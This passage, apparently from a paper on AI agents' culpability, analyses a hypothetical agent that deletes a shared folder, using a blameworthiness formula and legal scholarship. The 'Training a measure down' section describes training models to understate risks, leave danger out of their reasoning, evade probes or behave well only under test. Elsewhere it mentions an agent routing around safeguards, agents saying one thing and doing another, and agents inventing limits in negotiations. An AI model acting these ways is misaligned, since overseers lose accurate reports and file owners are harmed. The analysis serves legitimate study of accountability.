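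When all the readings are low, the agent may have made an honest mistake, like John when he mistakes the treadmill button for a light switch. But John's mistake is less innocent if he threw away the gym's instruction booklet or ignored a warning sign above the button. William FitzPatrick holds that people are culpable for such ignorance if it comes from a vice such as laziness or arrogance and they could reasonably have been expected to do better. Levy objects that people with these vices don't see them as vices, so they have no reason of their own to change. That objection is stronger for an AI agent, because a person has usually had years to notice their own carelessness, while many agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones.

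### The disk-space case as a calculation

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, offer a way to see how much the choice of reading matters. They compare an act with each alternative the agent had. Let a be the act, b an alternative, and c the cost of each in effort, time or danger. The first step is to find how much the act raised the probability of the harm:

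δ = max(0, P(harm if a) − P(harm if b))

The degree of blameworthiness relative to b is then

δ × (N − max(c(b) − c(a), 0)) / N

where N is a number larger than any of the costs. The overall degree is the highest value for any alternative. Costs can reduce it a great deal. In one of their examples, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. The difference in probability is 1, the largest possible, but the alternative is so costly that Bob may deserve almost no blame. A larger N gives cost less importance, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of N is somewhat subjective.

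Suppose the disk-space agent could have asked the folder's owner and waited for a reliable answer, with no downside. It would then have deleted the folder only if that was safe, so the probability of a loss would have been zero. The agent's degree of blameworthiness for deleting without asking therefore equals its credence in the loss. The next table gives this degree for each reading, with 0.5% as an example of a credence under 1%. It also gives the expected value of each option, using the earlier payoffs of 1 and −99.

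| Credence in the loss | Degree of blameworthiness | Expected value of deleting at once | Expected value of asking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (consistent with the choice) | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.995 |
| 5% (stated) | 0.05 | −4 | 0.95 |
| 20% (token probability) | 0.20 | −19 | 0.80 |
| 60% (probe) | 0.60 | −59 | 0.40 |

The agent is 12 times as blameworthy with a credence of 60% as with one of 5%, and 120 times as blameworthy as with one of 0.5%. If every harmless alternative had cost a fifth of N more than deletion, its blameworthiness at each credence would fall by a fifth, but these ratios would stay the same.

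Some verdicts are the same for all four readings. If nothing is lost by asking first, asking is better than deleting immediately at any credence above zero. Otherwise it depends on the size of the loss. At a credence of 0.5%, for example, asking is still better if the loss is less than about half the value of the freed space. All four readings are also far below the practical certainty that the Model Penal Code requires for causing a harm knowingly.

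The agent also did not intend the loss under any of these readings, at least by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted unless the act affected that outcome. The disk-space agent wanted to free space, and would presumably have deleted the folder even if doing so could not have caused the loss.

Whether the agent was reckless is less certain. The readings fall on both sides of the 1% threshold, so if the agent could not have asked anyone, the verdict would depend on which reading was right.

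The degree of blameworthiness does not reflect how bad the harm is. A 5% chance of losing a temporary file and a 5% chance of losing someone's only copy both give 0.05, so an investigator has to weigh how serious the loss is separately. The measure also depends only on the situation before the act. If the folder turned out to have a backup, the agent would be just as blameworthy for risking it.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner sometimes judge an agent by probabilities other than its own. A drunk driver may sincerely think an accident unlikely, and a lazy doctor may believe a drug is harmless because he never read the warnings. For the doctor, they would use the probability he would have had if he had read them. If the evidence in the disk-space agent's context supported a 20% risk, then by this standard its degree of blameworthiness would be 0.20, whichever of the four readings was its actual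 credence. The actual credence would still determine what the agent was to blame for, which would be failing to see the risk if its credence was 0.5% and ignoring the risk if it was 20%.

### Training a measure down

If regulators judged an agent's foresight by a single measure, its developers would have a reason to lower that measure. Yamin and colleagues note that fine-tuning may lead a model to state systematically distorted probabilities. A developer could train the disk-space agent to divide every risk it reports by ten. Its 5% estimate would become 0.5%, which is below the threshold, even though the folder would be no safer.

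This kind of distortion is also hard to detect. It could pass both of Yamin and colleagues' tests, although Smolin and Wilder's prompts with stated thresholds might expose it.

Developers could manipulate other measures too. If they penalised an agent for writing about danger in its reasoning, it might learn to leave the danger out while still noticing it. Training against a particular probe might change how the network stores information about a risk, so that the probe misses it. A rule that counted all the information in the agent would reward developers for removing information about harm, which could make the agent more dangerous. A measure based on the agent's choices is harder to manipulate, because an agent trained to take precautions everywhere would be doing what regulators want. But the agent might learn to take precautions only when it seems to be in a test.

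If an agent's report is only a sign of its credence, manipulating the report makes the evidence less reliable without changing what the agent believes. But if the report is what makes it true that the agent foresaw a risk, training the agent to state a lower probability reduces its foresight, even if everything else about it stays the same. This is hard to accept, which is a reason to treat stated confidence as evidence of credence rather than a definition of it.

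Training can also change the belief itself. An agent convinced that every folder has a backup may not foresee a loss, however its developers convinced it. If they did so to keep its risk readings low, the developers would be the ones who foresaw the danger. Gervais and Nay discuss wilful blindness, a legal doctrine that treats deliberately avoiding knowledge as equivalent to having it. They suggest that it could apply to a company that declines to test how an opaque system behaves under stress in a high-risk setting. A company that trained away the warning signs would seem to have even less excuse.

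Investigators could make manipulation harder by using several measures, keeping some secret, and asking for records of how the developers trained the agent. But a change in a measure doesn't prove manipulation, because honest developers also train models to report their confidence more accurately. If an agent exaggerates risks, this training would lower the probabilities of harm it reports.

### Objective standards of care

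The law can avoid many of these problems by judging conduct against an external standard. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose two strategies for use when liability would normally depend on state of mind. The first is to presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The second is to require the people and companies that design, maintain and use the program to take reasonable care, or to meet a stricter standard where the law would require one of a human. Companies should not be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI.

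Ayres and Balkin explain why the law sometimes looks at what a person actually thought. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about online threats, the U.S. Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that the speaker understood how others would take the words, because fear of a mistaken prosecution might otherwise discourage lawful speech. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reason does not apply to current AI programs, which have no personal or political liberty to protect and cannot be deterred from speaking by fear.

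Ayres and Balkin apply their approach to a language model that invents a list of crimes and attributes them to a real person. In American law, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Ayres and Balkin see no point in looking for such a state in the model. They compare the model to a defective product, and would ask whether its designers took reasonable steps to filter out harmful content, test for it and warn users.

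For the deleted folder, a court could similarly ask whether the company should have made the agent request confirmation before permanent deletions, or tested it on machines that several people share. The court would not have to decide whether the agent's credence was 5% or 60%. Training the agent to state lower risks would not help the company, since it would not change what a careful company would have done. The readings could still be useful evidence. If the company's own tests had shown that probes often detected a danger the agent didn't mention, the company would find it harder to call the loss unforeseeable.

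Gervais and Nay also keep responsibility with people, but they think that denying intentions to AI underestimates how far the law already departs from actual mental states. They cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of this denial. Their framework has three layers:

- Status concerns whether an AI system is a legal person with rights, and they argue against treating it as one.
- Attribution concerns whether the law should treat the system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose.
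- Governance concerns how institutions manage risk and compensate victims, for example through liability rules and insurance.

A court could therefore treat an agent's conduct as intentional in a compensation claim but not in a criminal case, without making the agent a legal person in either.

Gervais and Nay propose five factors for attribution: how independently the system acts, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and where the company has deployed it. In the folder case, the agent itself chose the folder, and the user may have relied on it to manage files safely. Because the machine was shared, other people's files were at risk, although Gervais and Nay's examples of high-risk settings are areas such as finance and healthcare. Persistence would matter more if the agent had worked around a block on deletion.

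Gervais and Nay suggest that a court may draw an adverse inference when a company controls a system but cannot explain its behaviour. This would count against the company if nobody could explain why the agent said one thing and did another. The inference makes sense as a way to hold companies accountable, but being harder to understand doesn't make an agent foresee more. The framework therefore supports treating conduct as intentional without showing what the agent expected.

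In criminal law, Gervais and Nay locate recklessness in the human decision to deploy a system. They support this with an experiment in which an agent had to build a server while files went missing and settings became corrupted. In 50 trials, it sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal. In 100 simulated negotiations, agents also made up budget limits without being told to. Such results make it harder for companies to say that persistent or deceptive behaviour took them by surprise, but they don't show how likely an agent thought it was that anyone would be hurt.

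Objective standards can settle who should compensate the owner of the files and what precautions companies must take, but not whether the agent would deserve blame if AI agents could be blameworthy. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite the psychologist Fiery Cushman's finding that people judge how wrong an act was largely by what the agent believed and wanted, but that their judgements about punishment also depend on what the agent caused. The two kinds of judgement could differ in the case of the deleted folder. A company that took no precautions could be liable even if its agent never suspected that the files were irreplaceable. Another company could have taken every reasonable precaution, and its agent could still have written that the loss was likely, found a way around the safeguards and deleted the folder. A court that applied a negligence standard might then find nobody at fault, even though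 the agent had foreseen the harm.
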